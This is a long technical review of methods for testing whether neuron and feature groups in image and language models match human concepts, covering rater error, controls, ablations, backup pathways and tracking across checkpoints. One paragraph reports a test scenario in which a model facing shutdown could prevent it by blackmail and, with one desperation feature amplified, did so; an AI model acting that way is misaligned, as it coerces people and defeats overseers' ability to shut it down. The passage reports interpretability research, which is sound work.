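Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on the ten dog photographs in a set of 1,000 and 0 on all the others. Its activation has a correlation of 1 with the label "dog". If 100 of the photographs show animals, the correlation with "animal" is only 0.30, because the neuron is inactive on 90 of them. If two of the dogs are poodles, the correlation with "poodle" is 0.45, because that label excludes the other eight dogs. The correlation is therefore lower for labels that are too broad or too narrow, while a test on the top ten images would give "dog" and "animal" the same perfect result.

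A real neuron will usually score below 1 even with the right label, because it responds to some dogs more strongly than to others and the label only distinguishes dogs from everything else. To score a group, a checker would have to combine its members' activations, for instance by averaging them. One odd member might make little difference to the average, so the members would still need an intruder test even if the group scored well.

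Scoring a label this way requires someone to judge, for every image, whether the concept is present. In the study by Oikarinen and colleagues, a task of 15 images cost 6 cents, or 0.4 cents per judgement. At that price, scoring one label for one neuron with three judgements for each of 50,000 images would cost $600. Doing the same for all 2,048 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-50 would cost about $1.2 million.

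### How mistakes by raters affect the score

Raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that their raters were wrong about 23% of the time, even though every rater had more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Speed may be part of the reason, since a task took about 15 seconds and raters spent roughly a second on each image.

When a concept is rare, a rater with a 23% error rate will mark mostly images that don't contain it. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images and one rater judges all of them. The rater would correctly mark about 8 of the 10, but would also mark 23% of the other 990, or about 228. Only about 3% of the marked images would contain the concept.

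The table shows what happens if we take the majority opinion of several raters who make mistakes independently. The last column gives the correlation we would measure for a neuron that is active on exactly the right 10 images and should therefore score 1.

| Error rate | Raters per image | Correctly marked | Wrongly marked | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1 | 8 | 228 | 0.13 |
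| 23% | 3 | 9 | 133 | 0.21 |
| 23% | 9 | 10 | 35 | 0.45 |
| 13% | 1 | 9 | 129 | 0.21 |
| 13% | 3 | 10 | 46 | 0.39 |

With three typical raters per image, a perfect match between neuron and concept would look like a poor match. Three raters who were more careful, with an error rate of 13%, would do almost as well as nine typical raters.

A majority vote may help less than the table suggests, because raters' mistakes are not fully independent. A photograph of a toy dog that misleads one rater will probably mislead others. Oikarinen and colleagues tried to account for this by giving each image its own error rate, but the results were slightly worse than with a single rate. They suggest that even nine ratings may be too few to estimate how difficult an image is.

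Better raters could make a large difference. Oikarinen and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In a test with ten neurons, kappa was 0.395 for the paid raters and 0.774 when three of the researchers judged 150 samples for the same neurons. In the main study, it was lower than in either case, at 0.274 for one network and 0.191 for another. Poor labels also lowered agreement. Some of the automatically written ones, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were nearly useless, and even careful raters could not apply them consistently.

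### Reducing the cost

Oikarinen and colleagues reduce the cost by choosing more carefully which images to show and by making better use of the ratings.

If a concept appears in 1% of images, a random sample of 100 will contain about one example, which is too few to estimate a correlation. The researchers therefore use importance sampling. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, first estimates which images contain the concept. The program then picks images more often if they are likely to affect the correlation, such as images that seem to contain the concept and activate the neuron strongly. It makes 20% of its picks at random so that images SigLIP scored wrongly can also appear.

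This selection would distort the result if all the chosen images counted equally, so the program weights each image by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the image's chance of selection in a random sample and *q* is its actual chance. An image that was ten times as likely to appear under this selection counts for a tenth as much. On average, importance sampling reached the same accuracy with about a thirteenth as many images.

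Importance sampling reduces error more when SigLIP recognises the concept well. With 180 images per neuron, it reduced the average relative error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly. For concepts that SigLIP recognised little better than chance, the error fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

To make better use of the ratings, the researchers replace the majority vote with a probability. Let π be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and let η be the error rate. If *k* out of *m* raters say that the concept is present, Bayes' rule gives

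P(present) = π(1 − η)^*k* η^(*m*−*k*) / [π(1 − η)^*k* η^(*m*−*k*) + (1 − π)η^*k* (1 − η)^(*m*−*k*)]

With π = 5% and η = 23%, three positive ratings out of three give a 66% probability that the image shows the concept. Two out of three give only 15%, because when a concept is rare, it is more likely that two raters were wrong than that the concept is present. A majority vote would treat both images as certain examples. π can be the same for every image, or SigLIP can supply a different value for each. This method reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

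Together, the two methods reduced the cost about 40-fold. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $2,160, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. They estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy. Based on their test with ten neurons, they still expected the measured correlations to be off by about 20% with SigLIP and 25% without it.

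### What the scores mean

The study covered 100 neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B-16, another image classifier, with labels from five automatic methods. The best method's average correlation was only about 0.2. Rater mistakes can't fully explain this low result, because the same method scored only 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.30 for ViT-B-16 in a separate evaluation that used SigLIP instead of people.

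Scores varied widely between neurons. Several neurons in ViT-B-16 scored above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only for Alpine ibexes and mountain goats. One neuron in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single-concept label could describe it well. The top-ranked method was the only one designed to explain the whole range of activations. Two methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones, partly because they described the strongest activations too specifically.

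Setting a pass mark for these scores would be risky because they depend on how the ratings are combined. For ViT-B-16, the same ratings gave the best method an average score of 0.12 with majority votes, 0.10 with the Bayesian method when π was the same for every image, and 0.25 when SigLIP supplied π. The ranking of the methods was fairly consistent, so the scores are more useful for comparing labels than for deciding whether a single label is good enough. The method for combining ratings, like the clustering settings, should stay the same across checkpoints.

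A low score is also ambiguous, because the label may be wrong or the neuron may respond to several things that no short label covers. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoder features. Most evaluations involve writing a one-sentence explanation of a feature and then testing how well it predicts the feature's activation, which makes it hard to separate the quality of the explanation from how interpretable the feature is. The intruder test helps because it needs no label. If raters find the outsider easily but the label scores badly, it makes sense to look for a better label before changing the network.

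### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

If a group passes a test for the concept "dog", how closely it matches the concept depends on which images the test covered. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of match for sparse autoencoder features. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs, *C*, and compares it with θ, the set of inputs that activate every feature in a group.

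- A group detects "dog" if it is active on every dog in the data. It may also be active on cats.
- It separates "dog" if it is active on every dog in the data and on nothing else there.
- It approximates "dog" if the match also holds for inputs unlike anything in the data.

When the match is imperfect, Zhang and colleagues measure the separation error as the sum of two shares of the data:

error = μ(θ \ *C*) + μ(*C* \ θ)

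The first term, contamination, is the share of inputs without a dog on which the group is active. The second is the share of inputs with a dog on which the group is inactive. Detection requires only the second term to be zero. The error for approximation has the same form but also counts regions where there are no data.

When a concept is rare, this error can make a useless group look good. If 10 of 1,000 images show dogs, a group that is active on 9 of them and on 5 other images has an error of 0.006. A group that is never active has an error of only 0.010. Zhang and colleagues mainly used the F1 score in their experiments, which combines precision and recall and does not reward a group for being inactive on images without dogs. The first group has an F1 score of 0.75, and the inactive group has a score of 0.

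Top-activating examples do not establish any of the three levels. They can reveal contamination among the strongest activations, but not whether the group misses some of the dogs. The butterfly neuron in AlexNet fails even at detection, since some monarch butterflies do not activate it.

To test whether a group detects dogs, a checker has to collect images of dogs and see whether the group is active on all of them. Testing whether the group separates dogs from other things also requires images without dogs, especially images of similar things. A correlation measured on a representative sample covers both, but only for the kinds of image in that sample. If the sample contains no wolves, a group could separate dogs from everything else in it and still respond to wolves.

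Approximation is the hardest to establish, because nobody can test every possible input. In an experiment with artificial two-dimensional data, Zhang and colleagues found that a single feature separated one concept perfectly. When they also counted inputs from regions without data, the best group of features for the same concept reached an F1 score of 0.93. The single feature's boundary was a straight line between the concept and the rest of the data, and its active region extended far beyond both. Real representations have many more dimensions, which leaves even more space untested. A checker can look for failures with unusual inputs, such as drawings, toys and related animals, but passing these tests does not prove that the group approximates the concept.

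The same experiments illustrate why judging a group can be better than judging its members individually. One feature can draw only one boundary, so it cannot isolate a concept that lies in the middle of several others, but a few features together can surround it. For one such concept, the F1 score rose from 0.41 with one feature to 0.85 with four. But Zhang and colleagues count a group as active only when all its features are active, so the score often fell to zero when they added too many, because hardly any input activated them all. Before testing a group, a checker therefore needs to decide whether "active" refers to all the members, any of them or their average, since a group that detects "dog" under one definition may miss most dogs under another.

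### Concepts that people have no word for

Every test that uses labels assumes that someone can name the concept. This may be a particular problem early in training, when groups can respond to things that only begin to resemble familiar objects. Park and colleagues describe a neuron that first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. Few raters would come up with "dark-eyed circle" unprompted, and a rater who wrote "eye" at that stage would be describing the neuron's later behavior.

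The intruder test still works in such cases, because raters only have to see that the examples are alike. They can also sort examples into piles that look similar and invent names afterwards. For a score that covers the whole dataset, researchers could show raters ten images that activate the group, instead of a label, and ask them to pick out new images that show the same thing. Their choices would give the values of *c*ᵢ for the correlation. Some of the ten images would have to activate the group more weakly, or raters would learn only what the images with the strongest activations have in common.

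Importance sampling is harder when a concept has no name, because SigLIP needs text to compare with each image. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the neuron's activations and more often picks images with unusually high or low ones. It was less efficient than using SigLIP but much better than random sampling, so testing an unnamed concept need not cost much more.

Raters may also lack the knowledge to recognise a concept. In a network trained on medical scans, a group might respond to a pattern that a radiologist would recognise but an untrained rater would not. The untrained rater would probably fail to find the outsider, and the group would look incoherent. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that paid online raters may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, and that some subjects may need expert raters.

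Sometimes no expert will know the concept either. Zhang and colleagues note that models may discover concepts unknown to their users, which could be valuable in science and may help people correct their own labels. They also argue that separation is not enough to establish such a concept, because a group can fit the existing data while covering large regions that contain no data. A person who finds a coherent group without a name can record it as "unnamed" and collect new examples that might contradict the pattern. Marking the group as a mistake just because nobody can describe it could lead people to remove something useful the network has learned.

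## Testing a group with controls and interventions

A group can pass an intruder test and score well on its label even if training did little to produce it. The pattern may come from the inputs, from chance in the grouping program, or from the collection of text or images that raters saw. To tell these explanations apart, a checker can run controls, which repeat the procedure with one thing changed. Groups should look worse if the checker replaces the trained network with an untrained one. They should still appear after a change that ought to make no difference, such as a new random seed.

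### An untrained network

An untrained network has random weights and has learned no concepts, so any coherent groups in it must come from something other than learning. Filan and colleagues used shuffled networks as a similar control for groups based on connections.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on language models from the Pythia family, choosing models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

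- the trained model
- its checkpoint from step 0, before any learning
- copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual input, so that the same word looked different every time

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 features. It then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted each explanation. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Only the version with inconsistent inputs scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

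A random network can produce readable features because it turns the same token into the same numbers each time, and an autoencoder can pick up that regularity. One feature of the largest model at step 0 responded to the word "trainers", and its top-activating examples were about people who train others, medical training equipment and sports shoes. Raters would easily spot an outsider among these examples, although the network had not learned what any of them meant.

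This control matters most for early checkpoints because they are closest to the untrained network. If raters find 60 of 100 groups coherent after 1% of training, but also find 55 of 100 coherent at step 0, training may explain little of that coherence. The actual step-0 checkpoint is the best comparison here. Heap and colleagues found that the copies with new random weights resembled the trained model more than the step-0 checkpoint did, possibly because they kept the scale of the fully trained weights.

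It also helps to measure how many different tokens a feature responds to. Heap and colleagues used the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation, over its top-activating examples, that falls on token *i*. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and an accurate explanation. Features of random models mostly stayed with one or a few tokens. A group that responds to "puppy", "spaniel" and "hound" is therefore better evidence of learning than a group whose examples all contain the word "dog".

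A companion control keeps the trained network but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed the features' directions at random values, let them move only slightly from random starting values, or fixed at random which inputs would trigger each feature. The restricted autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). An interpretable feature is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the network's own way of dividing up its activity.

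Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. A rater could therefore check every group and still miss a rare concept because the autoencoder had never recovered it.

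### A different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much a sparse autoencoder's features depend on its random initial weights. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network with the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Because features have no fixed order, the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature with one counterpart in the other autoencoder so that the average similarity was as high as possible.

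Each feature has two sets of weights, one that determines when it is active and one that gives its direction in the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both sets matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this definition, two autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared 30%. Training more autoencoders slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in an average Pythia autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

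Features without a counterpart in the other run were less interpretable on average, but many still seemed interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865, above the average of 0.72, but its nearest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A rater looking at its examples would have had no reason to suspect that a run with a different seed might not learn it.

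A feature's disappearance doesn't prove that it was meaningless, because two autoencoders may cover the same part of a network's activity with different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, where unstable features seldom recurred individually but were concentrated in low-dimensional spaces that did recur. These features had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and most responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

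Groups may therefore be more reproducible than their members. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tested this by clustering an image model's features by direction and comparing the cluster centres across training runs. A score of 1 means the runs agreed as well as repeated clusterings of the same features. ConSDL, the most consistent method tested, scored 1 with 192 features per cluster, 0.94 with 12 and 0.88 with three. Other methods fell further behind as the clusters became smaller. So a broad group such as "animals" could be reproducible even when its division into dogs, wolves and foxes is not.

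For optional supervision, it would be useful to show raters how often each group reappears when the autoencoder is retrained. Retraining the autoencoder alone is enough for this. Retraining the whole network tests whether such networks tend to learn the concept, but a group that appears in only one network can still matter in that network.

### A different dataset

The top-activating examples depend on the dataset, which can be misleading, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of the early language model BERT. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer responded most strongly to questions about the meaning of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with dates. On sentences from novels, its top examples described people taking documents or other objects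 out of bags and pockets.

The researchers then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both judges found a pattern for 80% of neurons and for only 14% of random sets, so the judges were not simply imagining patterns. But they also found patterns for 82% of random directions in the network's activations. Across four datasets, an average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

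Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. Within one region, the sentences furthest along any direction form a cluster, so they really are alike. The same direction leads to a different cluster in another region, so it may have no single meaning across datasets.

The obvious control is to repeat the inspection on several datasets and compare the group with random directions on each. Mixing sources within one dataset also helps. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used text from a varied collection and studied neurons that predict a particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text. A checker can look for this by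 listing the source of each top-activating example.

### A few very large activations

Many language models produce a few extremely large activations, often at the start of a text. These can make an unimportant feature look important. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that up to 99.9% of the variance in a layer's activations can lie along one direction, the first principal component.

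An autoencoder can reproduce a direction in many ways. In an invented example, it has to produce the activations (100, 0). It could use one feature with direction (1, 0) at strength 100. It could also use two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 83.3, because their second components cancel. Switching off one of these two features changes the output to (50, 66.7) or (50, −66.7), which is a large change even though neither feature represents anything.

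Each training run produces a different combination of such features, and their large effects put them at the top of any ranking by importance. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 features that did the most damage when switched off had no match in another run. Among 50 randomly chosen features, about 27 had no match. A checker with limited time would probably inspect the most important features first, and would therefore spend that time on features that depend on the random seed.

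The large direction also hides errors in the reconstruction. If it holds a share *w* of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, then

error outside the direction / total error ≈ 1 / (1 − *w*)

When *w* = 0.97, the error outside this direction is about 33 times the reported error. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside this direction.

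Delisle and Tan remove the large direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A checker can also avoid retraining by leaving any feature noticeably aligned with the large direction out of the ranking. This excluded at most 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. The sharing rate across all features stayed between 44% and 68%, so the correction does not solve seed instability in general.

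The problem depends on the model, the layer and the autoencoder. In two Gemma models, the direction held 70–78% of the variance and the top features were highly reproducible from the start. Autoencoders with a penalty on feature strength also avoided the problem. In the example above, the single feature needs a total strength of 100 and the pair needs 167, so the penalty favours the single feature.

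Crosscoders have the same weakness. In Pythia-1.4B, removing the direction from both sets of activations raised the recurrence of a crosscoder's top 50 features from 3–4% to 83–93%. Pythia-160M is also affected, which may partly explain why Stecher and colleagues, who used a crosscoder on that model, found much larger effects for features that were hard to describe than for readable ones.

### Agreement between methods

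If several methods based on different principles select the same neurons, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods that rank neurons by how closely they relate to a given concept, such as a part of speech. One of the simplest, Probeless, takes a neuron's average activation on words that belong to the concept and subtracts its average activation on all other words. Other methods train a classifier to recognise the concept and rank neurons by their weights in the classifier.

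The researchers compared the top 10 to 50 neurons that each method selected from a layer of 768. In BERT's first layer, Probeless and one of the classifier methods overlapped by 66%, although they work differently. Two closely related classifier methods overlapped by up to 64%. Some other methods overlapped with any alternative by at most about 30%, still far more than the less than 3% for a random selection.

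Agreement between methods is limited evidence that they are correct. Fan and colleagues note that similar methods can form a "lobby" that outvotes a better one, and that a method that finds entirely different neurons will get a low score even if it is right. Methods that use the same dataset can also share its peculiarities, so all six might agree about neuron 221 on the Quora questions and still be wrong about its wider meaning.

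Labelling methods can disagree for less worrying reasons. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reran CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on 100 random resamples of the same data. CLIP-Dissect tended to give abstract labels, such as "fostering", while Network Dissection tended to give concrete ones that changed less between resamples. A stable label can still be wrong, since Network Dissection sometimes missed concepts that CLIP-Dissect identified.

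Different groupings can also look equally good. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used several clustering methods to divide the activity of 50 neurons, then asked a language model to tell the clusters apart. All the methods did similarly well, so the test could not determine which division was closest to the network's own.

Methods that start from human labels are harder to compare with those that don't, because a labelled concept may correspond to several features. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) counts a concept direction **v** as recovered if it is a sum of the features' directions **d**ᵢ with no negative weights:

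**v** = Σ αᵢ**d**ᵢ, with all αᵢ ≥ 0

A "dog" direction from labelled photographs could match a combination of "dog face" and "dog body" features. But an autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons, and with enough features, almost any direction can be written as a combination of them. A match is therefore stronger evidence when it needs only a few features.

### Switching a group off

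Controls can show that a group is not an accident of the procedure, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention. If the network uses a group to recognise dogs, switching that group off should harm performance on dogs much more than on other things, and more than switching off random neurons would.

Let *A* be the network's normal accuracy and *A*ᴳ its accuracy with group *G* switched off. The specific effect of the group is

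*S*(*G*) = [*A*(fit) − *A*ᴳ(fit)] − [*A*(other) − *A*ᴳ(other)]

where "fit" refers to inputs that match the label and "other" to inputs that do not. The checker then calculates *S* for many random groups of equal size and subtracts their average:

excess(*G*) = *S*(*G*) − average *S*(random groups)

The table gives an invented example with groups of eight neurons, in percentage points.

| Switched off | Drop on dogs | Drop on other images | Specific effect *S* |
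|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, labelled "dog" | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Group B, labelled "dog" | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Random groups, average | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Group A has an excess of 17 points. If none of 99 random groups has a specific effect as large as 18, a group no different from them would have had only a 1% chance of ranking first. A checker who tested only dog photographs would have approved both groups, because group B's intervention harms performance on dogs as much as group A's does. But group B's intervention also harms performance on everything else, so its label does not describe its role.

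The random groups should come from the same layer and be about as active as the tested group. Otherwise, that group might stand out only because its neurons are active more often.

Amplifying the group tests the opposite prediction, that the network should become more likely to answer "dog" for images without dogs. Researchers can also restore a group to its state at an earlier checkpoint, as in an experiment with ConceptEvo.

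"Switching off" can mean several things. Researchers may set a neuron to zero, to its average, or to the value it has on another input. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu put these choices on a single scale. They take two inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a true and a false version of a sentence, on which the neuron has activations *a* and *a*′. Replacing *a* with a value *v* moves the neuron a fraction

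*k* = (*a* − *v*) / (*a* − *a*′)

of the way to its state on the opposite input. If *a* is 6, *a*′ is 2 and the neuron's average is 5 (invented numbers), setting it to the average gives *k* = 0.25, and setting it to zero gives *k* = 1.5. The first removes little of the signal, while the second pushes the neuron beyond anything that either input would produce. Two teams could thus report very different effects for the same neuron. The random groups need the same kind of intervention as the group under test, and a result that holds for several kinds is more convincing.

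### Labels tested by observation and intervention

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They checked whether each neuron responded as its explanation predicted and whether the model used the neuron in a way that matched the explanation.

For the first test, the researchers sampled 300 explanations from the 0.6% that best helped GPT-4 predict neuron activations. For each explanation, they collected sentences containing words that fitted it and sentences that activated the neuron. Average precision was 0.64, meaning the neurons were inactive on about a third of the inputs that fitted their explanations. Average recall was 0.50, meaning the explanations covered only half of the inputs that activated the neurons. The average F1 score was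 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday" in another sentence.

GPT-4's own scores did not reveal these errors, and their correlation with F1 was −0.1. Each neuron's score was based on only ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds to "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. Five random passages would rarely expose this error because "2001" is so rare in ordinary text that they will almost never contain it.

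Huang and colleagues also tested sets of neurons with similar explanations. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the neurons' activations whether an input fitted the label, and did the same with random neurons.

| Neurons in the set | F1, matching explanations | F1, random neurons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
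| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |

Larger groups scored higher, but the scores of random groups rose much faster with size. A group of 16 neurons had an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.60 for one neuron, but any 16 neurons in the layer would achieve most of that score. Comparison groups must therefore be the same size as the group being tested.

For the intervention test, the researchers used tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They ran the model on the same sentence with "2000", recorded the activations of the chosen neurons, and inserted them while the model processed "2023". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

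They chose neurons in three ways: by the score of a relevant explanation, at random, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test sentences. On most tasks, choosing by explanation worked about as well as choosing at random, with a modest advantage only for numbers. Choosing by activation worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect. The neurons therefore did carry the information, but the explanations pointed to the wrong ones. On most tasks, a person using the explanations to decide which weights to correct would have done about as well by picking neurons at random.

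No intervention on a single neuron changed the model's answers as predicted, and even the smaller effective sets contained hundreds of neurons. This is a reason to test groups, although a group that large is hard for a person to inspect. GPT-4's explanations from 2023 do not represent what current models can write. However good the explanation is, a model can still encode a concept without using it.

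### Similar features with different effects

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary experiment from May 2026 in which two similar features had different effects on a model's answer. When the model answered a question about the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to mean "green" were active. They had similar top-activating examples and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

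The second feature connected to later features that handle colour codes, the strings of digits that specify colours on web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue instead. A checker who had tested the feature only on the question about grass would have concluded that the model didn't use it. A lack of effect can mean that the test used the wrong inputs, so a checker should try several tasks that could involve the concept.

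The researchers then assembled ten sets of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each set by how likely they were to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score |
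|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Judgments based on top-activating examples, the usual basis for human checks, were hardly better than guessing. Information about later features helped, but not enough to replace an intervention. The exact scores are uncertain because there were only ten sets.

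The choice between such features can matter for safety. In a test scenario, a model learned that it would be shut down and could prevent this by blackmail, which it normally refused to do. Anthropic amplified several features related to desperation, all of which a rater could have given the same label, but only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

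### Backup pathways

Even with suitable inputs, a group that the network relies on can look unused, because other parts may compensate when the group is switched off. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one of a language model's attention layers, which move information between words, another attention layer had a larger effect than before. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation across model sizes and families, though it was usually incomplete.

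In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Gong, Lu and colleagues give an example in which GPT-2 has to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads help to produce the name, and the model's score for "Mary" is normally 2.57 higher than for "John". Switching off all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. If researchers switch off the backups as well, the damage is 1.9 times the total from removing each head separately.

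Both sets of heads would be easy to dismiss. The main heads seem unimportant because the backups replace them, and the backups seem unimportant because they do little while the main heads work. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation and individual effect in the intact network can always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They therefore measure each candidate *u* twice, once with the main set *M* in place and once without it:

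growth(*u*) = effect of removing *u* when *M* is off − effect of removing *u* when *M* is on

A backup component has an effect only when the main set is off, while an irrelevant component has little effect whether the main set is on or off. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew when the main set was off identified the eight known backups with an area under the curve of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area under the curve fell to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the heads they replaced.

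Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for apparent compensation. Some components may push against a group all the time, and their opposition weakens when the group's signal does. Nothing has to switch on. To test this, they gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most when a model judged statements as true or false. If a backup switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise. Instead, contributions changed in a nearly straight line:

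*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here *E* is a component's contribution to the right answer, and λ runs from 1 (the normal signal) to −1 (the signal from the opposite statement). "Own" is the part of *E* that does not depend on the signal. A negative slope γ means the component opposes the signal. The researchers tested 81 components across four language models. Of these, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative for 52. The researchers had selected the components for their connection with words about truth, so these proportions may not apply elsewhere.

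Under either explanation, the drop in performance understates what the group does in the intact network. A checker can get a better estimate by switching the group off while holding later components at their normal activations, which stops them from compensating. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads in GPT-2 and held the backups they had identified at their normal outputs, the margin in favour of "Mary" fell sharply.

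Backups can also make a correction fail. If people remove a group because it responds to something they object to, such as watermarks, the network may continue to use watermarks through a backup. Removing the group would not show that the correction had worked, so they would need to test the network on watermarked images again.

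## Following groups from one training checkpoint to the next

Tests on one checkpoint show what a group does at that point in training. Under optional supervision, labels and corrections have to remain valid as training continues, so a program must be able to find the same group in each new checkpoint.

### What changes between checkpoints

A neuron keeps its place in the network, but training changes its weights, so neuron 150 may respond to different things at different checkpoints. In VGG-16, Park and colleagues found a neuron that responded to orange circles early in training and to hands later. A rater who labelled it "orange circle" early in training would have been right, but the label would have been wrong by the later checkpoint.

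An autoencoder trained on the next checkpoint produces its own list of features in its own order, so the 150th feature in one list has no connection with the 150th in the other. Matching features by direction can also fail, because the network may change the direction it uses for a concept. Suppose it represents "dog" along (0.8, 0, 0.6) at one checkpoint and along (0, 1, 0) at the next. These directions are at right angles, so a dog photograph that measured 5 along the old direction now measures 0 there, even if the network recognises dogs as well as before.

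Comparing features' responses is often safer than comparing their directions. If two features are active on the same inputs, a program can treat them as the same feature even when their directions differ. But a feature's responses can also change gradually, for instance from all animals to only dogs, and then someone has to decide how much change makes it a different feature.

### ConceptEvo's shared map

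On the shared map of ConceptEvo, the system by Park and colleagues, neurons with similar top-activating images lie close together. The map stays the same throughout training, and a neuron moves across it as its response changes. The program builds the map from one fully trained network, the base model, and then adds other networks and checkpoints:

1. For each neuron in the base model, it collects the 10 images that activate the neuron most. It uses a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images.
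2. For each image, it lists the neurons that have this image in their top 10, shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next. It repeats this many times, so neurons that share more images form more pairs.
3. It gives each neuron a random position **v**, consisting of 30 numbers, and adjusts the positions to pull paired neurons together and push them away from random ones.
4. It gives each image a position too, chosen so that the average position of a neuron's top images is as close as possible to the neuron's own position.
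5. For a neuron in any other network or checkpoint, it finds the top 10 images and averages their positions.

In step 3, the program maximises the following sum over all pairs of neurons *n* and *m*:

log σ(**v**ₙ · **v**ₘ) + Σ log(1 − σ(**v**ₙ · **v**ᵣ)) + Σ log(1 − σ(**v**ₘ · **v**ᵣ))

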